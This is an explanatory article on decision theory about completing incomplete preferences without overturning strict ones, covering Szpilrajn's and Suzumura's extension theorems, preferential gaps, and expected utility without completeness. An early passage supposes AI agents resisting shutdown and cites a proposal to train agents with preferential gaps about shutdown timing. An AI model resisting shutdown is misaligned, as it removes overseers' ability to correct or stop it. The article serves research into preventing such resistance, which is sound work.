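# Completing Incomplete Preferences Without Overturning Strict Preferences

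## What incomplete preferences are and what it means to complete them

In decision theory, an agent (such as a person, a firm or a computer program) has incomplete preferences when, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor counts them as equal. Completing these preferences means filling in the missing comparisons so that the ranking covers every pair. There is usually more than one way to do this, and some ways change preferences the agent already had.

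Since at least the 1950s, economists and philosophers have argued about preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. The debate reached artificial intelligence through a proposal to train AI agents that have no preference about how long they run before shutdown, and so lack that reason to resist it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes this proposal. The agents need incomplete preferences, so the proposal could fail if capable agents tend to complete theirs.

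### Preference, indifference and gaps

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, defines the usual preference terms using a single relation. An agent weakly prefers A to B (A ⪰ B) when it holds A to be at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ⪰ B holds and B ⪰ A does not. It is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both A ⪰ B and B ⪰ A hold. When neither holds, the agent has not ranked A against B.

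Preferences are transitive when A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C together imply A ⪰ C. They are complete when, for every pair of options, at least one of A ⪰ B and B ⪰ A holds. An agent can consistently have preferences that are transitive but incomplete. Lederman's example is a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. She strictly prefers gaining one of each to keeping what she has. But when she is offered four apples for two of her oranges, she neither weakly prefers the trade to her current holdings nor weakly prefers her current holdings to the trade.

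Someone who has no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may have no ranking of them. Improving one option slightly helps to tell the two cases apart. A person who is indifferent between two envelopes, each with three dollar bills in it, will have a preference as soon as somebody adds a fourth bill to one of them. Suppose she also has no preference between a career as an accountant at $60,000 a year and a career as a clown at $40,000. She would certainly take $61,000 over $60,000 for the same accounting job, but she may well still have no preference between the two careers if the accountant's salary rises to $61,000, which suggests that she has no ranking of them.

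She is indifferent between the envelopes, since any improvement or worsening of either one would give her a preference. She has a *preferential gap* between the careers, which is a lack of preference that persists through some improvement or worsening of one option. Preferences are incomplete when they contain preferential gaps.

The test depends on transitivity. The agent strictly prefers the improved option, A+, to A (A+ ≻ A). If the agent is also indifferent between A and B, then A+ ⪰ A and A ⪰ B, which gives A+ ⪰ B. If B ⪰ A+ held as well, then A ⪰ B and B ⪰ A+ would give A ⪰ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So the agent must strictly prefer A+ to B. A transitive agent with no preference between A+ and B therefore cannot be indifferent between A and B.

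The test also requires an option that improves on A or B. If A and B were the only options, indifference and a gap would have the same practical effect. Lederman notes that people who defend incomplete preferences generally hold that a large enough improvement does produce a preference. For example, a salary of $300,000 a year would probably make the accountant's job preferable.

A small example based on the careers is enough for most of what follows. A+ is the accountant's job at $61,000, A is the same job at $60,000, and B is the clown's job at $40,000. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A and has not ranked B against either.

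### Choosing without a complete ranking

The textbook advice to pick the best option fails here. An option is *optimal* if the agent weakly prefers it to every available option, and none of A+, A and B is optimal. The agent does not weakly prefer A+ to B or B to A+, and it strictly prefers A+ to A.

The agent can still choose by a weaker standard, under which an option is *maximal* if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. In the example, A+ and B are maximal, but A is not, because the agent strictly prefers A+ to it. *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray's teaching slides on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, gives an example with the same structure but higher stakes, in which the options are saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a slightly larger sum. If someone judging these options cannot rank saving the life against either prize, the maximal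 options are saving the life and winning the larger prize.

Every optimal option is maximal, since no option is strictly preferred to one that is at least as good as all the others. The converse relies on completeness. If no option y satisfies y ≻ x, and every pair is ranked, then x ⪰ y for each y, so x is optimal. If x and some y are unranked, x can be maximal without being optimal. But an agent with transitive strict preferences always has at least one maximal option when it chooses from a finite list. It can start at any option and keep moving to one it strictly prefers. Because it can never return to an option it has left, it eventually reaches a maximal one.

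Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that the weaker standard matters in practice because people often have to choose before they have finished judging their options. Someone who must accept one of several job offers by Friday can pick a maximal one and so avoid taking an offer she ranks below another. Her choice doesn't necessarily mean that she preferred that offer to the rest.

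### Three things called completing

Writers on this subject use "completing" for three activities, and a result about one of them can easily pass for a result about another.

In mathematics, completing a ranking means adding the missing comparisons. If A+ ≻ A and B is not ranked against either, one completion is A+ ≻ B ≻ A. Mathematicians ask whether any complete and transitive ranking agrees with the original, and how many such rankings there are. Completing a ranking in this sense doesn't change any agent, and no agent has to act on the result.

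An agent can also complete its own preferences, by changing them or by binding itself to act as if they had changed. The philosopher John Broome discusses an example in a volume on incommensurability edited by Andersson and Herlitz. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that a person in this position can commit himself to his mother, which gives him a new reason to stay and so may settle the comparison. She allows that he may also "drift" into one option without committing himself. Broome adds that commitments seldom make a person's preferences fully complete, because the values he creates for himself may be as hard to weigh against one another as the old ones.

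An observer can also watch what an agent does and find a complete ranking that fits it. Economists use the term *revealed preferences* for the preferences that an observer attributes to an agent from its behaviour, including what it will pay to bring about. Completeness can look almost trivial on this approach, and *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) records a common defence of it, that "people, in the end, make choices". The same paper points out that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, recognised in 1954 that indifference is hard to distinguish from incompleteness. He worked with the relation "is not preferred to", which holds in at least one direction between any two options as long as the agent never strictly prefers each to the other. The relation is therefore complete, but it treats indifference and gaps in preference as the same thing.

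An agent can choose a maximal option every time and still make choices that no complete ranking fits without overturning its strict preferences. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A+ to A, and takes B over A+ on Monday and B over A on Tuesday. The ranking B ≻ A+ ≻ A fits these choices. A second agent with the same preferences also takes B over A+ on Monday, but takes A over B on Tuesday. A ranking that fits the second agent's choices must place B at least as high as A+, and A at least as high as B. By transitivity, it must then place A at least as high as A+, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for A+ over A.

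### What can happen to a strict preference

From here on, a *completion* is a complete and transitive ranking built from an incomplete one. Three options have thirteen complete and transitive rankings, counting ties, which we can sort by whether they keep A+ ≻ A, replace it with a tie, or reverse it.

| Fate of A+ ≻ A | Number | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as a strict preference | 5 | B ≻ A+ ≻ A; B ~ A+ ≻ A; A+ ≻ B ≻ A; A+ ≻ B ~ A; A+ ≻ A ≻ B |
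| Reduced to indifference | 3 | B ≻ A+ ~ A; A+ ~ A ~ B; A+ ~ A ≻ B |
| Reversed | 5 | the five rankings in the top row, with A+ and A exchanged |

A *preserving completion* keeps every original strict preference strict and in the same direction. Any other completion overturns at least one of them, either by reversing it or by reducing it to indifference. Reversing A+ ≻ A requires deleting the comparison A+ ⪰ A, but reducing it to indifference only requires adding A ⪰ A+, so a procedure that never removes a comparison can still destroy a strict preference. At the extreme, a ranking that puts all options level is complete, transitive and consistent with every weak preference the agent had, but it gives no guidance on what to choose. The table shows that preserving completions exist for the careers. Extension theorems address whether they exist for every incomplete ranking.

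### Whether the gaps are real

Completeness is one of the axioms of utility theory, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how numbers can represent an agent's preferences over gambles. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without this axiom, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of them. He thought that, like the others, it was false as a description of people, and he found it hard to accept even as a standard for them. For example, someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the chances are swapped, yet be unwilling to name the exact chance at which she would be indifferent between the cocoa and the gamble. Aumann saw no reason why rationality should require her to name one.

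A good deal of evidence bears on whether people's actual preferences are complete. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count someone as having a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in how the options are presented, and they review experiments in which it does not. In one, Amos Tversky and colleagues described two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who simply chose between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people saw the same options with one figure missing and named the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive. From those answers the experimenters inferred that only 12% favoured the full clean-up. The two methods ought to agree if people have a stable ranking. A defender of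 completeness could reply that each method reveals a complete ranking, but that people have different rankings in different settings. The experiments are therefore evidence against preferences being both stable and complete, but they do not refute completeness alone, and they leave open what a rational agent would do.

Philosophers have mostly argued from examples like the two careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh (2025) revised, credits Joseph Raz with a well-known one. A person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one either. If the original careers were equally good, the improved legal career would be better than the musical one, so they are not equal. The encyclopedia calls two options *incommensurable* when neither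 is better and they are not equal. Raz's example applies the improvement test to value instead of preference. Duncan Luce published the older version, for preferences, in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the argument but denies that such options are incomparable. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they work in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one so poor that Mozart is plainly more creative. Mozart is therefore comparable with the worst sculptor. Chang thinks that such a small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. She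 concludes that a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par", holds between the two men. Her argument closely resembles the argument that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed, and critics have objected to it on roughly that ground.

The rival view is that the gaps are only apparent. One version attributes them to ignorance, so that one career is better or the two are equal, but the chooser does not know enough to tell. Broome defends another version, on which "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. He analyses a vague term as a set of precise ones, called its sharpenings, and treats a statement as definitely true when it is true on all of them. For the careers, each sharpening is in effect a preserving completion. A+ ranks above A on all of them, but B's position varies. It is then indefinite whether B is better than A, but there is no definite gap.

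Broome's main argument for this view concerns an agent who gives up A+ for B and later gives up B for A. The agent ends with something definitely worse than what he started with, yet if the gaps are real, each choice taken alone seems permissible. On the vagueness view, at least one of the swaps was definitely a mistake, even if nobody can say which, because on every sharpening either A+ is better than B or B is better than A. Broome's other support, a "collapsing principle" about comparatives in general, is weaker by his own account, since he now accepts that it has counterexamples, though he still thinks it may hold in common cases.

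Chang replies in the same volume that stipulation can resolve vagueness but not hard choices. If a man is borderline bald, people can settle the matter by stipulating that he counts as bald. If someone stipulates that banking is a better career than interior design, how the careers compare is still an open question. Defenders of the vagueness view have attributed this difference to the anxiety that accompanies large decisions. Chang answers with the example of a teacher comparing two children's finger paintings. Little depends on which is more beautiful, yet stipulation still does not settle it. Her reply seems strong against the idea that hard choices are merely verbal, but weaker against Broome, who does not claim that an agent can make a choice easy by redefining a word.

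Most of this dispute is about what is better, which is a separate question from what an agent prefers. A program that picks between A and B at random, picks between A+ and B at random, and always picks A+ over A has a preferential gap in the sense defined above, regardless of which options are actually better. Wlodek Rabinowicz connects the two questions. According to the encyclopedia, he proposes that two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. If he is right, a person who faces two careers on a par may rationally rank them or leave them unranked, and an agent is permitted but not required to complete its preferences.

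## Adding comparisons while keeping every strict preference

An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences can always complete them without overturning a strict preference. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that any transitive strict ranking can be extended to a transitive strict ranking that covers every pair.

Szpilrajn's theorem covers rankings without ties. The economist Kenneth Arrow later stated a version that allows ties, and Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968 using Szpilrajn's theorem, as Bossert (2008) recounts in *Suzumura Consistency*. In this version, if an agent's weak preferences are transitive, there is a complete and transitive ranking that contains every original comparison x ⪰ y and keeps every x ≻ y strict. This ranking is a preserving completion, and it also keeps the original ties. Both results concern sure outcomes, such as a job at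 a known salary. Completions over gambles have to meet further conditions.

### One comparison at a time

For a finite list of options, the proof is a procedure that an agent could carry out. Suppose the agent's preferences are transitive and it has not ranked x against y. The agent first adds x ⪰ y. This may break transitivity, because the agent may not have ranked some option a with a ⪰ x against some option b with y ⪰ b. So the agent also adds a ⪰ b for every such a and b.

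One round of these additions restores transitivity. To check this, suppose the enlarged ranking contains a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c.

- If both comparisons are old, a ⪰ c is old too.
- If a ⪰ b is old and b ⪰ c is new, then b ⪰ x and y ⪰ c. It follows that a ⪰ x, so the round has also added a ⪰ c. The case where only a ⪰ b is new works the same way.
- They cannot both be new. If they were, y ⪰ b and b ⪰ x would hold in the original ranking, which would give y ⪰ x, and the agent had not ranked x against y.

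The round also leaves every strict preference intact. Suppose the agent started with a ≻ b and the round added b ⪰ a, which would reduce the preference to indifference. The round adds b ⪰ a only if b ⪰ x and y ⪰ a. Together with a ⪰ b, this gives a chain in the original ranking:

y ⪰ a ⪰ b ⪰ x

Transitivity gives y ⪰ x, which again contradicts the assumption that x and y were unranked. The procedure also cannot reverse a strict preference, because it never deletes a comparison.

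The agent then picks another unranked pair and repeats the round. A list of n options contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each round ranks at least one new pair without unranking any, so the procedure must finish. Similar reasoning shows that every comparison it adds is strict. Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, used a computer to check a proof of this stronger result, that an agent with transitive preferences can complete them without creating any new ties.

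An agent that wants to rank x and y equally can add both x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x, and then add the comparisons that follow. This also preserves every strict preference. If a ≻ b and these additions produced b ⪰ a, the same chain would show that the agent had already ranked x against y, in one direction or the other, so there would have been no gap to fill. An agent can therefore fill any single gap by ranking x above y, y above x, or the two equally.

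Adding one missing comparison often determines others. In the two-career example, the clown's job (B) can go in five places relative to the two accounting salaries (A+ ≻ A), so there are five preserving completions.

| Completion | What the agent adds | What transitivity then settles |
|---|---|---|
| B ≻ A+ ≻ A | B above A+ | B above A |
| B ~ A+ ≻ A | B level with A+ | B above A |
| A+ ≻ B ≻ A | A+ above B, and B above A | nothing further |
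| A+ ≻ B ~ A | B level with A | A+ above B |
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B | A above B | A+ above B |

Four of the five completions take a single new judgement. Only the one that puts the clown's job between the two salaries takes two.

### Infinitely many options

With infinitely many options, the rounds may never end. If an agent continued forever and pooled all the comparisons it had added, the resulting ranking would still be transitive and keep every strict preference. A failure of either kind would involve only two or three comparisons, so it would already have appeared after some finite number of rounds.

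This is enough whenever someone can list the options as first, second, third and so on. The agent goes through the pairs in a fixed order and, whenever a pair is unranked, ranks the option earlier in the list above the other. It reaches any given pair after finitely many rounds, so a computer program that can look up the original preferences can work out how the completion ranks any two options.

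Some collections, such as all the points on a line, are too large to list in this way. The usual proof for them relies on Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory, which implies that the ranking has at least one extension to which no more comparisons can be added. That extension must be complete, since if any pair were unranked, we could add a comparison between them.

Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, the assumption that one can select a member from each of infinitely many sets, even without a rule for doing so. Szpilrajn's theorem follows from a somewhat weaker assumption, but proving it still requires some form of choice. Bertrand Russell's example of infinitely many pairs of socks helps to show why. Left and right socks look alike, so there is no rule for picking one from each pair. If an agent has not ranked any sock against any other, a completion without ties would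 rank them all, and so would pick out the higher sock in each pair. In this example the agent could avoid the difficulty by ranking all the socks equally, but the general proof that Zeller and Stevens checked, which allows ties, also uses a form of Zorn's lemma.

The proof shows that a completion exists but does not describe one. An agent cannot follow a ranking that nobody can specify, so for some very large sets of options the theorem has little practical value. Often, though, one can describe a completion explicitly without the theorem. The consumer in Lederman's example, who wants more apples and more oranges but has no exchange rate between them, could adopt one. If she counts each orange as worth two apples and ranks bundles by total value, she still prefers more of both. She also becomes indifferent to trading four apples for two oranges, a trade she could not rank before.

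### Preferences that are not yet transitive

The preferences an agent has formed may not be transitive, since someone may prefer x to y and y to z without ever having compared x with z. In *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023) see nothing wrong with leaving x and z unranked when x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z, though they think it reasonable to rule out z ≻ x.

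In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura found exactly how far preferences can depart from transitivity and still have a completion that keeps everything in them. A ranking is *Suzumura consistent* if it contains no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. In symbols, there are no options with

x₁ ⪰ x₂ ⪰ … ⪰ xₙ and xₙ ≻ x₁

Suzumura proved that a ranking has a preserving completion that also keeps its ties if and only if it meets this condition. Bossert (2018), in *Suzumura-consistent relations*, calls the result "a clear and unambiguous dividing line", since Szpilrajn had shown only that transitivity is sufficient.

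The condition is necessary because completions are transitive. A completion that keeps every weak preference in the cycle must therefore include x₁ ⪰ xₙ, so it cannot keep xₙ strictly above x₁.

To show that the condition is sufficient, we start with a consistent ranking and add x ⪰ y wherever a chain of weak preferences leads from x down to y. The enlarged ranking is transitive. It would turn a strict preference a ≻ b into a tie only if a chain led from b down to a, but that chain and a ≻ b would form a forbidden cycle. So the enlarged ranking keeps every strict preference, and the agent can complete it by the earlier procedure. Adding these comparisons sometimes forces a new tie. If an agent is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but has not compared x with z, any completion that keeps both ties must also tie x and z.

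The simplest ranking with no preserving completion is a cycle of three strict preferences:

A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A

A transitive ranking that keeps the first two preferences must put A above C, which reverses the third. Majority voting can produce such a cycle even when each member's preferences are complete and transitive. If three committee members rank the options A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, then the committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Suzumura introduced his condition while studying collective choice.

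A tie can also make completion impossible. Bossert and colleagues give the example of an agent with x ≻ y and y ≻ z who is indifferent between x and z. Transitivity requires x ≻ z, so no completion keeps all three comparisons. The ranking x ≻ y ≻ z keeps both strict preferences and gives up only the tie. If only the strict preferences must be kept, a completion exists as long as they do not form a cycle. Lahiri (2002) proves this for finite lists in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*.

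Bossert also connects Suzumura's condition with money pumps, which are series of choices that leave an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. An agent that violates the condition and starts with xₙ would trade it for xₙ₋₁, which it regards as at least as good, and continue up the chain until it held x₁. It would then pay to get xₙ back. Suzumura consistency rules out such losses only when the agent regards what it receives in each trade as at least as good as what it gives up. An agent with Suzumura consistent preferences can still end up worse off by trading A+ for B and then B for A, if it regards neither option in each trade as at least as good as the other. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal study of whether AI agents with incomplete preferences can avoid losses, mostly assumes Suzumura consistency in place of transitivity.

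### What the completions have in common

The comparisons shared by all of an agent's preserving completions are exactly the ones the agent started with. Dushnik and Miller proved this in *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941) for rankings without ties, using completions without ties.

Half of the proof is immediate, because every preserving completion contains all the original strict preferences. For the other half, suppose that the agent has not ranked x against y. It could begin the completion procedure by putting either x or y on top. Some completion therefore ranks x above y and another ranks y above x, so no ranking of the two is common to all completions.

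In the careers example, two completions are enough to recover the original ranking, because B ≻ A+ ≻ A and A+ ≻ A ≻ B agree only that A+ is above A. Dushnik and Miller call the smallest number of tie-free completions that recovers a ranking its *dimension*. Suppose Lederman's consumer ranks one bundle above another exactly when it has at least as much of both fruits and more of one. Her ranking also has dimension two. One completion ranks bundles by apples and uses oranges to break ties, and the other does the reverse. For every number n, some ranking needs exactly n completions.

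This theorem provides the mathematics for the view that gaps in a ranking are cases of vagueness. If the sharpenings in John Broome's account are all the preserving completions of an incomplete ranking, then the comparisons that are true on every sharpening, and therefore definitely true, are exactly those in the ranking.

The match also means that listing the comparisons that definitely hold cannot settle the dispute between vagueness and genuine gaps, because the list is the same on both views. The views differ over compound statements, such as the statement that B is better than A+, worse than it or equally good. Each of the five completions in the table ranks B above A+, below it or level with it, so a defender of vagueness can hold that this statement is definitely true, even if there is no fact about which of the three relations holds. Someone who believes in genuine gaps holds that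 the statement is false.

The original ranking also doesn't determine which completions count as sharpenings. All five completions together yield the same definite comparison as the two that put B at the top and the bottom. But the claim that the clown's job falls between the two accounting salaries is definitely false if only those two count, and indefinite if all five do. Broome's view therefore requires more information than the incomplete ranking contains.

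### Treating every gap as a tie

The agent cannot complete the ranking of careers by the simpler method of counting every lack of preference as indifference. If the agent were indifferent between B and A+ and between B and A, transitivity would require indifference between A+ and A, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. As the table shows, the agent can count either lack of preference as indifference, but not both.

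The method works for some rankings, and we can say exactly which. The notation x N y means that neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x, whether the agent ranks x and y as tied or has a gap between them. Treating every gap as a tie gives a new ranking, ⪰\*, in which x ⪰\* y whenever the agent does not strictly prefer y to x.

The new ranking is complete, because the agent cannot strictly prefer each of two options to the other. Its strict preferences are exactly the original ones, and it ranks x and y equally exactly when x N y. It is therefore a preserving completion as long as it is transitive, and it is transitive exactly when N is.

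If ⪰\* is transitive, then so is N. Suppose x N y and y N z. Then x ⪰\* y and y ⪰\* z, so x ⪰\* z. Similarly, z ⪰\* y and y ⪰\* x, so z ⪰\* x. Therefore x N z.

For the other direction, suppose that N is transitive, and that x ⪰\* y and y ⪰\* z. The aim is to show that x ⪰\* z. If this were false, the agent would have z ≻ x, and there would be three cases to consider:

- If x ≻ y, then z ≻ x ≻ y gives z ≻ y, which contradicts y ⪰\* z.
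- If y ≻ z, then y ≻ z ≻ x gives y ≻ x, which contradicts x ⪰\* y.
- If neither holds, then x N y and y N z. Since N is transitive, x N z, which contradicts z ≻ x.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so x ⪰\* z.

This condition is closely related to the test that separates indifference from a preferential gap. If N is not transitive, there are options with x N y and y N z where the agent strictly prefers one of x and z to the other, say x to z. Then x is an improvement on z, and the agent has no preference between y and either of them, so there is a preferential gap between y and z. Conversely, any preferential gap makes N intransitive. So an agent can treat every lack of preference as a tie only if it has no preferential gaps among its options. Some writers on AI agents call having such gaps *strong incompleteness*.

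Suppose a teacher gives essays letter grades and has no view about how essays with the same grade compare. Her preferences meet the condition. She can rank all the B essays as equally good without changing any of her existing judgements, because each B essay is worse than every A essay and better than every C essay.

People can fail the condition because they cannot detect small differences, even when their values don't conflict. Bossert and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment that Duncan Luce published in 1956. Most people cannot tell a cup of coffee from one that contains 0.1 grams more sugar, but a hundred such steps lead from an unsweetened cup to one with 10 grams, which tastes quite different. Suppose a drinker strictly prefers the unsweetened cup to the cup with 10 grams and has no preference between neighbouring cups. If we record each pair of neighbours as a tie,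 the ties and the strict preference form a cycle that violates Suzumura consistency, and no completion can keep them all. If we record each pair as unranked, a completion can keep the strict preference, for example by ranking cups with less sugar higher. The strict preference is the same in both records, so whether a completion can keep the whole record depends on whether we treat neighbouring cups as tied or unranked.

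### Which completion?

Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that a completion exists but gives an agent no reason to choose one over another, and the number of completions grows quickly as options are added. Suppose the clown's job also comes at two salaries, and the agent prefers the higher salary within each career but doesn't rank jobs across careers. Thirteen completions then preserve every strict preference. With ten salaries for each career, more than eight million do.

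If an agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent and no chain of weak preferences links any two options in a group, the agent can also rank that group in any order, ties included, and still extend that ranking to a preserving completion of all its preferences. For example, if no such chain links any two of ten careers, the agent can rank them alphabetically. This theorem comes from a book by Bossert and Suzumura, and the machine-checked proofs of Zeller and Stevens include it.

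A systematic method doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Lahiri constructs a completion in layers, with the maximal options tied at the top, the maximal options among the rest tied beneath them, and so on. For the careers, A+ and B form the top layer, which gives B ~ A+ ≻ A. An agent could just as well build from the bottom, starting with the options that it does not strictly prefer to anything. A and B then form the lowest layer, which gives A+ ≻ B ~ A. Both methods keep the agent's strict preference, but only the first ranks the clown's job as equal to the better-paid accounting job.

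Economists often rule out some completions by requiring further properties. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017), for example, surveys work on completions that must also be continuous, which roughly means that very small changes in an option cannot cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Such requirements need not leave just one completion. For instance, if Lederman's consumer has to value bundles at a fixed exchange rate, she still has to choose the rate.

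The order in which an agent adds comparisons can matter too. Suppose the agent in the two-career example considers two proposals, one to rank B above A+ and one to rank A above B. Each is compatible on its own with the agent's preference for A+ over A, and the agent accepts any proposal about a pair it has not yet ranked. If it considers B against A+ first, transitivity also puts B above A, so it rejects the second proposal and ends with B ≻ A+ ≻ A. If it considers A against B first, it ends with A+ ≻ A ≻ B. The clown's job can therefore end up first or last, even though the agent's initial preferences and the proposals are the same.

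This happens because the two proposals, together with A+ ≻ A, would form a cycle. When a set of proposed strict preferences is jointly consistent with the original preferences, the agent reaches the same ranking whatever order it considers them in. But an agent that fills its gaps only as choices come up may make conflicting judgements, and its final ranking may then depend on which choice it faced first.

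## Completing preferences over gambles

Szpilrajn's theorem ignores how options are related, so it lets an agent fill one gap in its preferences without much regard to the others. Gambles make completing preferences harder because one option can be part of another. Suppose an agent decides to rank the clown's job (B) above both versions of the accountant's job (A+ ≻ A). It then compares two gambles, one with a 50% chance of B and the other with a 50% chance of A, each with unemployment otherwise. Szpilrajn's theorem allows the agent to rank the gamble on A higher, since the ranking would still be complete and transitive and would keep every original strict preference. But the gambles differ only in which job the agent might get, and it has already ranked B above A.

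Expected-utility theory excludes such rankings with two further axioms. Under *independence*, replacing part of a gamble with something at least as good never makes the gamble worse. In symbols, for any gambles p, q and r and any probability λ between 0 and 1,

p ⪰ q implies λp + (1 − λ)r ⪰ λq + (1 − λ)r

*Continuity* applies when the probabilities in two gambles, p and q, gradually approach limits. If the agent weakly prefers p to q at every stage, it must also weakly prefer the limit of p to the limit of q.

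Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that any complete and transitive ranking that meets conditions of this kind comes from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent ranks gambles by *expected utility*, the average of these numbers weighted by probability. We write u(p) for the expected utility of gamble p. An agent that wants an expected-utility completion must therefore find a single utility function that agrees with all its strict preferences.

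### Agreement in one direction

When Aumann dropped completeness from the axioms, much of the theory survived. Under suitable conditions there is still a utility function u such that

p ≻ q implies u(p) > u(q), and p ~ q implies u(p) = u(q)

Ranking gambles by u gives a preserving completion that also satisfies the expected-utility axioms.

The converse implications do not hold, because the function gives every gamble a number and so also ranks pairs that the agent has not ranked. Another function that fits the agent's preferences equally well may rank those pairs differently. Manolo (2002) points out in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that one such function is not enough to recover the original preferences. An agent that maximises it will always choose a maximal option, but the function does not show which other options were maximal.

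The result needs some form of continuity. Suppose an agent cares above all about saving lives and uses money only to break ties, so it strictly prefers any chance of saving a life to a dollar for certain. If a utility function u assigns 0 to getting nothing, 1 to the dollar and N to saving a life, then a 1/n chance of saving a life has an expected utility of N/n. This falls below 1 once n exceeds N, so no utility function agrees with all of the agent's strict preferences. These preferences violate continuity because the gamble approaches getting nothing as n grows, so continuity would require the agent to weakly prefer nothing to the dollar.

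Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one. Manolo reads the 1962 paper as suggesting that the approach fails with infinitely many outcomes, and finds this too pessimistic because Aumann's counterexample does not concern gambles. Manolo proves that independence and the continuity condition given above are enough for the approach to work whenever the outcomes form a *compact metric space*. Examples include any finite set of outcomes and the set of all sums of money from $0 to $1 million.

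### Sets of utility functions

A single utility function fills the gaps, but a set of functions can record them exactly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned this idea in 1944 and did not develop it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, published a full treatment, and Manolo's paper is a draft with the same title and abstract. The main theorem concerns transitive preferences over gambles whose outcomes form a compact metric space. These preferences satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

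p ⪰ q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U

The agent strictly prefers p to q when at least one function in the set puts p higher than q and none puts it lower. When some functions put p higher and others put q higher, the agent has not ranked the two gambles.

Several sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For example, adding the sum of two members to a set doesn't change the preferences it represents, because a gamble that does at least as well as another on both functions also does at least as well on their sum. Neither does multiplying a function by a positive number or adding a constant to it. Manolo proves that two sets of continuous, bounded functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set through these operations and taking limits.

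A function in U never reverses a strict preference, but it may give two gambles the same expected utility even though the agent strictly prefers one, as long as another function in U gives the preferred gamble a higher expected utility. The functions in U are therefore not always preserving completions.

### Weighting the functions

The agent can avoid such ties by combining the functions. Suppose two functions represent its preferences over careers, one measuring pay in thousands of dollars and the other measuring enjoyment from 0 to 100. The better-paid accounting job, A+, scores (61, 20), the other accounting job, A, scores (60, 20), and the clown's job, B, scores (40, 50). The agent strictly prefers A+ to A, since A+ pays more and is equally enjoyable, but it has not ranked B against either.

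To complete its preferences, the agent can choose a weight w for pay and rank every option by

w × pay + (1 − w) × enjoyment

If p ≻ q, then p scores at least as high as q on both functions and higher on at least one. When both weights are positive, p therefore has the higher weighted total. Ranking gambles by this total gives a preserving completion, and the ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms because the total is itself a utility function.

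| Weight on pay | Ranking of the careers |
|---|---|
| 0 | B ≻ A+ ~ A |
| Between 0 and 10/17 | B ≻ A+ ≻ A |
| 10/17 | B ~ A+ ≻ A |
| Between 10/17 and 3/5 | A+ ≻ B ≻ A |
| 3/5 | A+ ≻ B ~ A |
| Above 3/5 | A+ ≻ A ≻ B |

The table lists all five preserving completions of the careers. When pay has no weight, the agent becomes indifferent between the two accounting salaries. When enjoyment has no weight, the agent still ranks A+ above A, but it becomes indifferent between two jobs with the same pay even if it enjoys one more. A zero weight can therefore reduce a strict preference to indifference, but it cannot reverse one.

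Under expected utility, each new judgement also settles more comparisons. If the agent decides that B is exactly as good as A, the weight on pay must be 3/5, and this settles every comparison between gambles on these careers or any others that the agent scores the same way. On a plain list of options, the same judgement would settle only how B ranks against the options above and below A.

The method extends to infinitely many functions if the weights shrink quickly enough. Manolo takes a sequence of functions that together determine the ranking, rescales each so that its values stay below 1, and multiplies the nth function by 2⁻ⁿ. The sum is finite and every weight is positive, so it preserves every strict preference. Manolo uses this sum to prove that a one-way utility function exists.

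### When beliefs vary as well as values

So far the agent has known the probabilities. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, also considers agents without settled probabilities. If only the probabilities are unsettled, a set of probability distributions with a single utility function can represent the preferences. If the utilities are unsettled too, the representation may need a set of pairs, each with its own probabilities and utilities. Nau notes that such a set is typically not convex, so a weighted average of two of its pairs may fall outside it. This creates a problem for the weighting method.

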